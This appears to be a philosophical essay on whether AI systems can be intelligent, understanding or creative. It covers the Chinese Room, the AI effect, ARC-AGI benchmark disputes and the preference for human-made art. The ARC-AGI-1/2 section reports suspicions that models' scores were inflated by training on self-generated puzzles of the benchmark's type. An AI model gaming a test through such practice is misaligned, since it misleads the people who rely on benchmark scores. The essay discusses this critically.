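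Later history supports Dreyfus's account of skill more than the limit on machines that he inferred from it. Programs built from hand-written rules often broke down on cases their rules didn't cover. The systems that replaced them learn from examples how to recognize a face or continue a story, without anyone writing rules for these tasks. In later work, Dreyfus considered neural networks of this kind and doubted that they would generalize as people do without similar bodies and needs. Language models have neither, yet they can answer a very wide range of everyday questions. Dreyfus may still be right about physical skills, or about judgments that depend on having lived a human life.

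### The Chinese Room

Dreyfus expected machines to fail, but John Searle, also at Berkeley, was willing to suppose that they would succeed completely. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined himself alone in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes out the ones the rulebook tells him to. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, but Searle doesn't understand a word. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it handles symbols by their form, or syntax, and has no access to their meaning, or semantics. He concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

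The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. No single neuron understands English, but the person does, and perhaps Searle, the rulebook and the boxes together understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics said that his head would contain a second set of processes that does understand Chinese, though the Searle who speaks English would have no access to it.

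Neither side has a conclusive argument, because each relies on an intuition about a room that nobody has seen working. The scale of the room makes that intuition hard to trust. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word it produces. At one operation a second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years per word. Picturing a man with a book is therefore a poor way to find out whether the system understands, although its size doesn't show that it does.

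Searle also pointed out that nobody gets wet in a computer simulation of a rainstorm. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) answers that a brain thinking about rain doesn't get wet either. This misses his point, because nobody claims that the brain is producing rain. A better answer is that some simulations do produce the real thing, as when a simulated calculator gives real sums. Searle's opponents think understanding is like addition in this respect, rather than like rain, as he thought.

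His argument still has defenders. Landgrebe and Smith write in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* that language models fall short of any sort of intelligence because they merely compute the most likely sequence of symbols and don't know what they receive or produce. Someone who accepts the reply about the whole system will say that this describes the procedure but leaves open whether carrying it out amounts to knowing something.

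### Whether creating something requires intending to

Philosophers have made a similar argument about creativity. Berys Gaut imagines someone walking through a studio and knocking over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original picture. Gaut thinks this person hasn't been creative, and concludes that creativity requires intention. He says trees aren't creative either, even if their canopies are elegant. Dustin Stokes and Elliot Samuel Paul add that calling people creative praises them, and that people deserve praise only for what they are responsible for. If these arguments work and AI has no intentions, it can't be creative, even if its pictures are as good as a person's.

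Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) survey this debate in *Creativity Reconsidered*, a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, and argue for dropping the requirement of intention. They accept that AI has no conscious intentions. But they object that anyone who insists on intention must say that a great many people, including experts on creativity, are misusing the word when they call AI creative. In support, they show that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books and news stories. This is weak evidence, as they partly admit, because the phrase also appears in sentences that deny AI is creative, and it can simply mean AI for creative work. Even if most people do call AI creative, they could be wrong.

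Their own proposal is more persuasive. They suggest that to call someone creative is to infer that she has a creative ability, something in how she is organized that would let her produce new, valuable and surprising things in other circumstances too. This explains the spilled paint without requiring intention, because if the clumsy visitor knocked over paint a hundred more times, he would make a hundred messes. Intentions still matter because they are good evidence of the ability in people, but they aren't the only evidence. An image generator that produces a striking picture for one request after another is plainly not doing so by accident.

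The argument about praise is harder to answer this way. If being creative means deserving credit, ability may not be enough, and the credit for a machine's picture might belong to the person who requested it, the artists whose work trained the system, or nobody. But people also praise a singer's natural voice, which she did nothing to earn. Either way, the dispute is over what "creative" should mean, and both sides can agree on what the machine will produce.

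### The charge of anthropocentric bias

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues go through a list of such objections and reject them all. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and explain it in terms of breadth and depth. They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes. The first, named after the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier adds gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that language models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

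Chen and colleagues accuse many doubters of anthropocentric bias, or judging a non-human system by human standards that are irrelevant to the ability in question or that humans would also fail. They argue that we judge other people's understanding by their behavior, conversation and problem solving, and that we should judge machines the same way.

Chen and colleagues make the charge most clearly in their reply to critics who say that intelligence needs a body. They say that people would call an alien intelligent if it had no body and communicated by radio, so it is unfair to demand a body only of AI. But as Daniel Story objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, their definition uses human abilities as its measure, and some of the things people do with their minds involve moving about and handling objects. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026)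 explains why this is hard to settle. Humans are the only example of general intelligence available for study, so it is hard to distinguish what any general intelligence would need from what ours happens to have.

Other critics say that language models lack agency because they don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Will Conner, another commenter, objects that this comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when it meets a new situation. An oracle that always gave the right answer would be impressive, but Conner disputes whether it would have *general* intelligence.

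One objection is that models have no internal picture of the world. Chen and colleagues say that having such a picture requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A model can show this ability by answering questions. Searle would not accept the definition, because the man in his room could answer the same questions by following the rulebook.

They also consider the complaint that a child learns from a few examples while a model needs vast amounts of text. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took one. That is true of chess, but if intelligence includes dealing with unfamiliar things, then how quickly someone learns is part of how intelligent she is. Elisa Freschi, a philosopher who also commented on Daily Nous, thinks the gap shows that children recognize patterns while models rely on sheer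 quantity of data.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog post, doubts that there is a single answer to whether machines could match people, since human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities". AI could equal them in some abilities but not others. This seems right about the abilities, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a machine with all of them would still understand nothing.

### Why critics reject the charge

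Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argued on Daily Nous that behavior can't define intelligence. In principle, an enormous look-up table could list a suitable reply to every possible message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He also argued that it isn't bias to treat how an output was produced as evidence. Shoppers can tell real fruit at a glance, but if they learned that many people were working hard to make convincing fakes, they would be right to stop trusting a glance. Similarly, we know that other people have human brains and that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text. Maudlin isn't just favoring humans, since he said he would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

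Doubters are right that a model's origins matter when judging what its behavior shows. Its humanlike conversation is weaker evidence than a person's would be, because training on human conversation explains much of it. But a model's origins weaken some kinds of evidence more than others. A model that says it is sad may be repeating what sad people say, whereas a model that proves a theorem nobody has proved before can't have copied the proof.

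The look-up table is a stronger objection to the definition than to actual machines. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. No real system could store a reply to each one. A language model is far smaller and must work out its answers somehow. Maudlin considers this irrelevant because the table shows that a system without intelligence could give the right answers. He adds that language models prove such a system needn't be bigger than the universe, but this assumes that language models aren't intelligent, which is the question in dispute.

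In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues compare people and models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. He calls this symmetry "fictitious" because we know how language models work but don't fully know how human minds do. He argues that intelligence is the only explanation we have for human behavior. Language models, however, were designed to predict the next piece of text, and he thinks this mechanism explains what they do without any appeal to understanding. To establish that a system has general intelligence, he would want evidence that its behavior goes beyond what its known mechanism can account for.

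No machine could meet that demand, because a machine's mechanism produces everything it does. If neuroscientists fully explained human behavior in terms of neurons, then by Vannacci's reasoning we would no longer have grounds to call anyone intelligent. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, drew a similar contrast at the Manchester meeting in 1949, saying that a machine can be completely specified but a mind can't. Turing answered that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. Also, "predicting text" describes what developers trained a model to do, but explains little about how the model does it.

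In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) first criticizes Chen and colleagues for defining intelligence in terms of "cognitive tasks". He argues that if the phrase means tasks that need intelligence, the definition is circular. If it means anything that looks like such a task, the definition can't separate intelligence from mimicry. He compares this to defining gold as a yellow metal, which would make pyrite count as gold. Feser instead defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

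The complaint has some force, because defining intelligence by performance leaves out what Feser thinks matters. But his own definition doesn't settle the question either. A model that works through an unfamiliar proof appears to reason from one proposition to another, so he needs a separate argument that it isn't really reasoning.

Feser compares AI to stage magic. The magicians Penn and Teller produce illusions by ordinary means, so we know that they aren't doing real magic, however good the trick. He says AI likewise processes symbols according to their physical properties and not their meanings, so it can only simulate intelligence. He regards this as a plain conceptual point that needs no weighing of evidence. But we know why sleight of hand isn't magic, and we have no comparable account of why physical processing can't be thought. Neurons also respond to the physical properties of signals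 and not to their meanings. Feser can answer that human thought isn't wholly physical, as he has argued elsewhere, but then his case against machines depends on that much larger claim.

### What better performance can settle

Some of these arguments lead to predictions that have since been tested. Critics who call language models stochastic parrots have often inferred that the models must fail on truly new problems. One commenter on Leiter Reports said that models can interpolate, or fill in between examples they have seen, but can't extrapolate beyond them, and that there was no reason to expect original proofs from them. Another, who has written a book touching on the issue, replied that the distinction is hard to apply. He argued that the space of possible texts is so vast that almost any new input lies outside the examples, so by the usual definition models extrapolate constantly. He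 also cited the models' gold-medal performance on new olympiad problems.

The same discussion includes an assessment of AI solutions, from the start of 2026, to problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open. The researchers who obtained them warned that the right human expert could have solved these problems easily, and that some earlier AI solutions had turned out to be in the literature already. The results fall well short of great mathematics, but they show only a minimum for what AI can do. They are also hard to reconcile with the prediction that models must fail whenever a problem is new.

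Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, predicted that language models would decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, which is still an open question. Judges are sometimes moved by politics or social policy but leave this out of their written opinions, so a model can't learn their real reasons from the opinions. A commenter replied that this would show ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since a brilliant student who had read only the opinions would make the same mistake. Models might also learn about judges' motives from other sources, such as voting records or scholarship on judges.

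Later results have therefore weakened Lovelace's remark as a general rule, Dreyfus's doubts about machines without bodies, and the prediction that models must fail on new problems. No performance could weaken Jefferson's argument about feeling, or Searle's and Feser's denials of understanding, because all three are compatible with a machine that gives perfect answers. Better pictures would not weaken the argument that intention is required either, though evidence that a machine had intentions would bear on it.

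No improvement in a machine's performance would refute these arguments, so its failures can't add much support to them either. Feser mentions that AI programs can be "tripped up" and reveal that they don't understand, but he also says that fixing such errors would only make the simulation more convincing. A commenter on his post asked whether there was any specific thing that computers would never be able to do because they lack intelligence, and Searle's argument, at least, doesn't identify one.

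## The view that each machine success changes what counts as intelligence

When a program beats the world chess champion, someone who believes that playing chess well takes intelligence can conclude either that the program is intelligent or that chess takes less intelligence than she thought. The second reaction is the AI effect (in the older sense, not Santoro and Monin's), and it is common with many other tasks. Some people consider it an excuse, while others consider it learning from evidence.

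### What Tesler, McCorduck and Brooks said

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the early AI history *Machines Who Think* (1979), recalled that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple problems, critics said "that's not thinking". She also described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorbed the programs that worked, leaving AI researchers with only the problems they hadn't solved.

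The best-known statement of the idea is Tesler's theorem, named after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter reported it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". In *CV*, a list of his own sayings, Tesler wrote that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", in about 1970. The popular version is about which programs people call AI, while Tesler's is about what they accept as intelligence. A bank that stops calling its fraud detector AI may have no view on whether the detector is intelligent. Tesler's explanation resembled Turing's. He wrote that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they insist that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

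Rodney Brooks, who directed the AI laboratory at MIT, made both complaints in the spring of 2002. Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) quotes him as saying that "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical". People usually quote him as adding that we then call it just a computation, but in Prospect the ending, "boring old computing", is the columnist's. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *Lord of the Robots* (2002), Brooks complained about the label. He called it a "stupid myth" that AI had failed, when AI systems were already assigning airport gates and tuning fuel injection in cars without anyone noticing. That complaint applies less now that companies put the label on almost anything, but Tesler's still holds because people who call a product AI often deny that it is intelligent.

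All three were describing their critics, or their field's critics, from memory. None of them followed the same critics over time to see how often they changed their minds. This matters because the standard for intelligence can seem to change even when no critic has changed position. If one critic said in 1970 that chess takes intelligence, and a different critic says in 2026 that only understanding counts, neither has been inconsistent. Chen and colleagues' complaint that doubts retreat before each success has the same weakness unless the same people held those doubts.

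### Learning that a task was easier than it looked

According to Prospect, the founders of AI worked on separate problems such as chess and translation, hoping that solving them would lead to a general theory of machine intelligence. Suppose someone at the time was 80% sure that chess requires general intelligence, the ability to handle a wide range of unfamiliar problems. Then a program such as Deep Blue wins at chess but can do nothing else.

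If she was right about chess, such a program should be almost impossible. She might give it a probability of 2%, to allow for some mistake, such as help from human players that she had overlooked. If she was wrong about chess, engineers could well manage it, so she might say 50%. Now imagine 1,000 possible worlds that match her beliefs. In 800 of them chess requires general intelligence, and a narrow winner appears in 2% of these, or 16. In the other 200 it appears in half, or 100. She has just seen a narrow winner, so she must be in one of those 116 worlds, and chess requires general intelligence in only 16 of them. Her belief should fall from 80% to about 14%:

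0.8 × 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.14

The numbers are illustrative, but the result doesn't depend much on them. If she had started at 95%, she would still end at about 43%. She can conclude that chess wasn't the test she thought it was without disliking machines.

Researchers also revised their views in the opposite direction. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily play checkers at an adult level but couldn't see or move as well as a one-year-old. Brooks later wrote that early AI researchers had taken intelligence to be whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging. So the experts came to think that chess takes less intelligence than they had supposed and that telling a cup from a chair takes more. Although this new view gave more credit to the abilities machines lacked, Moravec and Brooks had little reason to protect humanity's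 lead, since they were trying to build machines with those abilities.

In the same 2002 interview, Brooks said that no vision system could look at a table and pick out a cell phone, a small clock and a piece of sushi, and he didn't think anyone had any idea how to build one. Neural networks learned to do this about ten years later, and few people now regard labeling photographs as a sign of general intelligence. The same calculation applies to those networks as to Deep Blue, because they could do little besides label photographs, though this may look like an especially unfair case of the AI effect.

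But anyone who revises her beliefs this way should also trust her own judgment about such tasks less. If she was confident that chess, then Go, and then recognizing objects required general intelligence, and was wrong each time, she should be much less than 80% sure about the next task she thinks of. If she is just as confident each time, she isn't learning from the evidence.

### When a machine succeeds at many tasks

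A language model is hard to dismiss as narrow because the same model can write programs, translate and discuss the law. People who define general intelligence by performance, as Chen and colleagues do, would call a model with enough breadth generally intelligent. Others mean an underlying ability that would carry over to problems unlike any in the training data, and they see breadth as evidence of that ability but not proof.

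Suppose one of these people starts out 10% sure that a certain system has general intelligence. She thinks it would succeed across so many tasks with a probability of 60% if it had general intelligence and 5% if it didn't. When it does succeed, her belief should rise to about 57%:

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57

A doubter can accept all of this except the 5% probability of such breadth without general intelligence. People have written about nearly everything, so a system trained on enough of their writing might do well at nearly everything by recombining it. If that makes the probability 50%, the belief that the system is intelligent rises only from 10% to about 12%. If the probability is 20%, the belief rises to 25%, and if it is 10%, to 40%. The belief passes 50% only if the disputed probability is below about 7%. Two people can therefore agree on everything the system does,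 reason correctly, and still disagree about whether it is probably intelligent.

The history of language models gives some reason to distrust the higher figure. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that as late as 2019 very few people expected such systems to exist by now. He had asked around in 2014 why nobody trained a neural network on all the text on the internet, but he didn't know what would happen if somebody did. Anyone who put the disputed probability at 50% back then should have given this training about an even chance of producing a broad system (0.06 + 0.45 = 0.51). Hardly anyone expected that result, so few people can have held the 50% figure then, and some of those who hold it today must have adopted it after seeing the result.

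They may have had a good reason. The success of language models could have taught them how much of human thought text records, which nobody knew in 2014. But people can make such an estimate fit any result if they choose it afterwards. A better way to estimate the amount is to give the models problems that no reading could have prepared them for.

### How to tell revision from evasion

One way to check whether someone is revising her standard fairly, without guessing at her motives, is to ask whether she stated it before a machine met it. Turing did something like this in 1950. As American Heritage recounts, he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Judges testing GPT-4.5 picked out the human only 27% of the time, so his forecast came true about 25 years late. He also predicted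 that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This second prediction, which is roughly the opposite of the AI effect, still hasn't come true.

It also helps to ask whether a skeptic applies the same standard to people. Judging people and machines differently can be fair, because the same performance can be evidence of different things. A child who multiplies six-digit numbers in her head is remarkable and a pocket calculator isn't, since the child must be doing it with a mind that does much else. Anthropocentric bias would be unfair, for example if the skeptic excused a failure in people but held it against a machine.

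Finally, a doubter should be able to say what result would satisfy her. She is being evasive if she calls a task decisive and then, once a machine has done it, decides that no task could be decisive. Searle would have answered that no performance could satisfy him, but that wasn't evasive, because he never offered performance as the test.

A doubter who does badly on these questions may still be right. An examiner who learns after an exam that a student saw the paper in advance should throw out the mark, even if she never announced a rule against it. Something similar may have happened with a well-known series of AI tests.

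### The dispute over ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published a benchmark now called ARC-AGI-1, a standard set of tasks for measuring AI systems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, so being good at something already practiced doesn't count. He made every puzzle different so that memorizing answers wouldn't help.

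The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, made rapid progress. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind, followed in March 2025, and models soon made progress on that too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the benchmarks, required a score of 85% for its grand prize. Nobody won the grand prize in 2024 or 2025, but contestants worked under computing limits that didn't apply to the big companies. As *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes, the 2025 contest winner scored 24% under those limits.

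The foundation accepted that the new models could adapt to unfamiliar problems to some degree, but it doubted that their scores reflected only this ability. The paper that introduced its next benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how a developer could get around the precautions. A model writes new puzzles of the same type, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of that type are unfamiliar to it. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. That is the correct color code for ARC puzzles, but the prompt did not mention ARC or colors.

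This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from practice. Still, the objection isn't obviously an evasion, because it follows from Chollet's 2019 definition and applies to people too. A psychologist would also discount the IQ score of someone who had practiced on a million similar questions. A model could overcome the objection by solving puzzles unlike any that are publicly available. The objection is weaker because nobody had said beforehand how much practice would be too much.

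### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It uses turn-based games instead of puzzles, played on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells with no instructions or stated goal. Players have to find out what each action does and how to win, and each game has at least six levels. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", so a model could have learned little about the games from reading. They also decided in advance that, to pass, an AI system must need no more actions than people do, on average, in games it is seeing for the first time. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported starting scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI.

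The first argument was about the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and The Decoder reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a far higher score when the company kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude company-specific settings to keep the comparison between models fair.

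In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning. In a run with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize took its human figures from roughly 500 members of the public, using the median among those who completed each level. This excludes everyone who failed, so it probably overstates human performance.

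TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, still a large improvement. It also reports that a harness built by Nvidia took another model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% to clearing every level. So some of the earlier low scores must have reflected how the models' memory was arranged, not only how well they could learn.

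To judge which harness is fairer, it helps to compare their conditions with those for people. A person playing the game remembers what she was thinking one move ago. If researchers wiped her memory after every move and left her only her notes, nobody would consider it a normal test of her intelligence. The standard harness is useful for ranking companies' models, but ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, which seems more than we would ask of ourselves. In a separate trial, Astra could write and run its own code. The human players had no such tools, and ARC Prize rightly credits that result to the model and its tools together.

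People also disagreed about what passing meant. TNW wrote that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. If so, this only resembles the AI effect, in which the makers of a test decide that it wasn't decisive once a machine passes. ARC Prize had said the games would test whether AI can explore, learn and adapt in unfamiliar situations, and it now accepts that Astra "clears this bar". In OpenAI's launch post, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize also volunteered that it had wrongly expected AI to go on needing many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. It would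 probably not have publicized that mistake if it were trying to keep machines from qualifying as intelligent.

The foundation's case is weaker on what would count as matching human intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target", and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers pick tasks because machines fail at them, machines will look far behind at every launch, however much they have improved. But the foundation's definition of AGI has remained the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, which is a demanding standard but one a machine could meet.

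ARC Prize is now considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement. Both are sensible things to measure, but it would be unfair to require them for general intelligence, which ARC Prize hasn't proposed. Most people never produce a major innovation, and nobody denies that they are generally intelligent. ARC Prize's other, more reasonable reservation is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas ordinary people cope every day with situations that have neither.

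Astra's result should make the doubter's 50% harder to defend, since there was no writing about these games for a model to recombine. The notes it kept while playing also look like those of a system figuring out rules. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", in a shorthand it had made up. A doubter can still suspect that it practiced on similar games, as with the earlier puzzles, because the foundation published sample games that a company could imitate by the thousand. Outsiders can't easily check this for a private model. They would have a better chance with an openly published system, which the foundation is asking for in its current competition. ARC Prize will announce the results on 4 December 2026.

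## The view that people care who made the thing

According to the fourth account of the resistance, much of what sounds like denial of machines' abilities is a judgment of value. A reader could accept that GPT-6 Astra learns unfamiliar games faster than she does, and even that it writes well, and still not want to read its novel. People who say that a machine's picture "isn't real art" may likewise mean that it isn't worth much to them, however good it looks. If so, they won't change their minds when machines improve.

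People defend this preference by saying that a work of art is an achievement, that it is a communication from someone with a life, or that the effort behind it is part of its worth. All three reasons are older than AI, and philosophers developed the first in debates about forged paintings.

### Art as an achievement

In 1937 the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam unveiled *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, which a leading authority called Johannes Vermeer's masterpiece. It was a forgery by Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter whom the critics had dismissed. He confessed after the war, when he was on trial for selling a national treasure to Hermann Göring. The painting looked the same after the confession, so it isn't obvious why anyone should have thought less of it.

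The writer Arthur Koestler thought that someone who pays for an original but scorns a copy she can't tell from it is confused, or a snob. The philosopher Denis Dutton disagreed in *Artistic Crimes* (1979). He imagined a man called Smith who loves a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes* until a friend tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the recording. Smith's enthusiasm disappears, although the sound hasn't changed. Dutton thought Smith was right to be disappointed, because he had been admiring something he believed a person had done with ten fingers. Dutton argued that every work of art is partly a performance in which somebody solves problems under certain limits, and that we can't understand the work without some idea of what its maker did. He considered forgery an artistic crime because it misrepresents that achievement.

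The same reasoning suggests that a sonnet could be a feat for a person but not for a language model that produces one in seconds. Kendall Walton, another philosopher, made a similar point about the speeded-up Liszt. He said that a believer may see God's hand in the Grand Canyon, but that making it would be "too easy to be impressive" for an omnipotent God.

But Dutton's argument is a better case for labelling machine art honestly than for rejecting it. He expected technology to keep changing what counts as an achievement, and he said he wouldn't oppose speeding up recordings electronically if it became accepted practice. Listeners who knew about it could admire the engineers. Similarly, a poem credited to a machine deceives nobody, and the people who built the machine may deserve some admiration. Dutton also thought it philistine to treat a forgery as worthless, and believed Van Meegeren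 had achieved something, though not what Vermeer had.

It can also be hard to say where the achievement lies. A contributor to the blog Philosophy of the Arts (2008) wrote that he could see no achievement in a machine's output. But he also quoted the artist Sol LeWitt, who said that in conceptual art the idea is what matters and carrying it out is "a perfunctory affair". Assistants drew many of LeWitt's wall drawings from his written instructions. Anyone who admires those drawings has accepted that the achievement can lie in the instructions, so someone who writes a really good prompt has at least a small claim to credit.

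George Newman and Paul Bloom (the psychologist who thinks people are natural dualists) tested whether ordinary people value art as Dutton does. *Art and authenticity* (2012) reports their five experiments on why people value originals more than duplicates. Christian Jarrett describes two of them in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (2012). In one, 180 participants estimated the value of two unfamiliar paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had happened to paint the same scene, and they gave the paintings similar values. The other half read that one artist had copied the other, and they gave the copy an especially low value and the first painting an especially high one.

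In the other experiment, 256 participants read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. Some read that the maker worked mostly by hand, and others that he relied on machinery. Participants valued the handmade bronze much more than the machine-assisted one, but the method made far less difference for the furniture. Newman and Bloom attribute this partly to contagion, the feeling that an object takes on something of whoever touched it. Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions* describes a later study in which participants said a copy lacked the "heart and soul" the artist had put into the original.

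These results fit Dutton's account of how people think, but estimates of value are an imperfect measure of it, because someone who doesn't care about originals still knows that they sell for more. Contagion also explains little about writing, because a novelist never touches the copies her readers buy.

### Art as communication

Leo Tolstoy argued in *What Is Art?* (1898) that an artist passes on feelings he has lived through, so that others share them. On this view, a poem about grief matters partly because somebody grieved. If so, Jefferson's demand for a sonnet written from felt emotion makes more sense as a statement of what he wanted from sonnets than as a test of whether a machine can think.

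Readers do react this way when an author misleads them about his life. In 2006 James Frey admitted that he had invented parts of his memoir *A Million Little Pieces*, and his publisher agreed to refund readers who felt cheated, although the text they had enjoyed hadn't changed. Private messages may be an even clearer case. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) describes a study by Liu and colleagues in which people received emails meant to console them. People had written all the emails, but recipients reacted badly to the senders when the researchers said that AI had helped. A condolence letter is supposed to show that a friend spent time thinking about you, and good prose can't replace that.

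*The Mind in the Object* reports studies closer to art. Among other things, the researchers varied whether an object's symbolic content came from a person or from software. They found that people value symbolic objects as human expression, but don't value functional or purely aesthetic objects in this way. Physical touch, scarcity and admiration for a creative performance couldn't explain the result, so communication seems to matter separately from achievement. Since a wallpaper pattern is usually valued only for its looks, the lack of human communication is a poor reason to object to one made by a machine.

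A reader who wants to hear from a particular person won't find that person in a language model's writing, which blends the work of millions of writers. This is true even if the model passes on the feelings of the grieving people it learned from, as one could argue it does.

### Effort as part of worth

The third reason is effort, which is the one people most often give in passing, as when they dismiss a generated picture because it took ten seconds. In 2004, Justin Kruger and three colleagues tested whether people judge work to be better when they think it took more effort. In their first experiment, people who were told that a poem had taken 18 hours to write rated it higher than people who were told it had taken 4. In the second, people compared two abstract paintings by the same artist. Half read that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half read the reverse. People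 tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer, including participants who considered themselves art experts. The third experiment used pictures of medieval arms and armor, and effort made more difference when the pictures were blurry and the quality was harder to see.

FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that Ziano and colleagues (2023) reproduced the finding about paintings but at first not the one about the poem, and that a revised attempt at the poem experiment gave mixed results. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, had already found that what people concluded from effort was easy to change. It depended on whether they had been prompted with the idea that good art takes effort or the idea that it takes talent.

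Kruger and his colleagues called their finding a heuristic, a rule of thumb for guessing quality when it is hard to judge directly. It therefore only weakly supports the claim that effort is itself part of a work's worth. Someone who uses hours as a clue to quality should no longer need that clue once she can see that the picture is good. James McNeill Whistler rejected pricing by the hour in court in 1878. When a lawyer asked whether he charged 200 guineas for two days' labor, Whistler said he charged it for the knowledge of a lifetime. A defender of effort can also count that lifetime, which a machine doesn't have, but she is then admiring the achievement more than the hours.

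### Why people still watch humans play chess

The preference for people is easy to see in chess, where nobody mistakes it for a claim that people play better. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history, peaked at 2882 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. Lists that rate programs put Stockfish, a free chess engine, above 3600. Human and program ratings aren't strictly comparable, but taken at face value, the gap predicts that Carlsen would score fewer than two points in 100 games against Stockfish.

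People have kept playing and watching chess even though engines play far better than the best humans. Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025, though many of those accounts must be inactive. Engines have their own competition, the Top Chess Engine Championship, but its audience is far smaller than those of the big human tournaments. In 2020, tens of thousands of people at a time watched PogChamps, a tournament for internet personalities who were mostly beginners, so chess audiences must want more than good moves.

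Chess's rules on cheating rest on the same distinction as Dutton's story about Liszt. In 2019 officials caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet cubicle during a tournament in Strasbourg, and the International Chess Federation later banned him for six years. An engine's advice improves a player's moves, but the game no longer counts as the player's achievement. Broadcasts of human games routinely show an engine's evaluation beside the board. Viewers accept that the engine is better than the players, and they enjoy using its evaluation to spot the players' mistakes.

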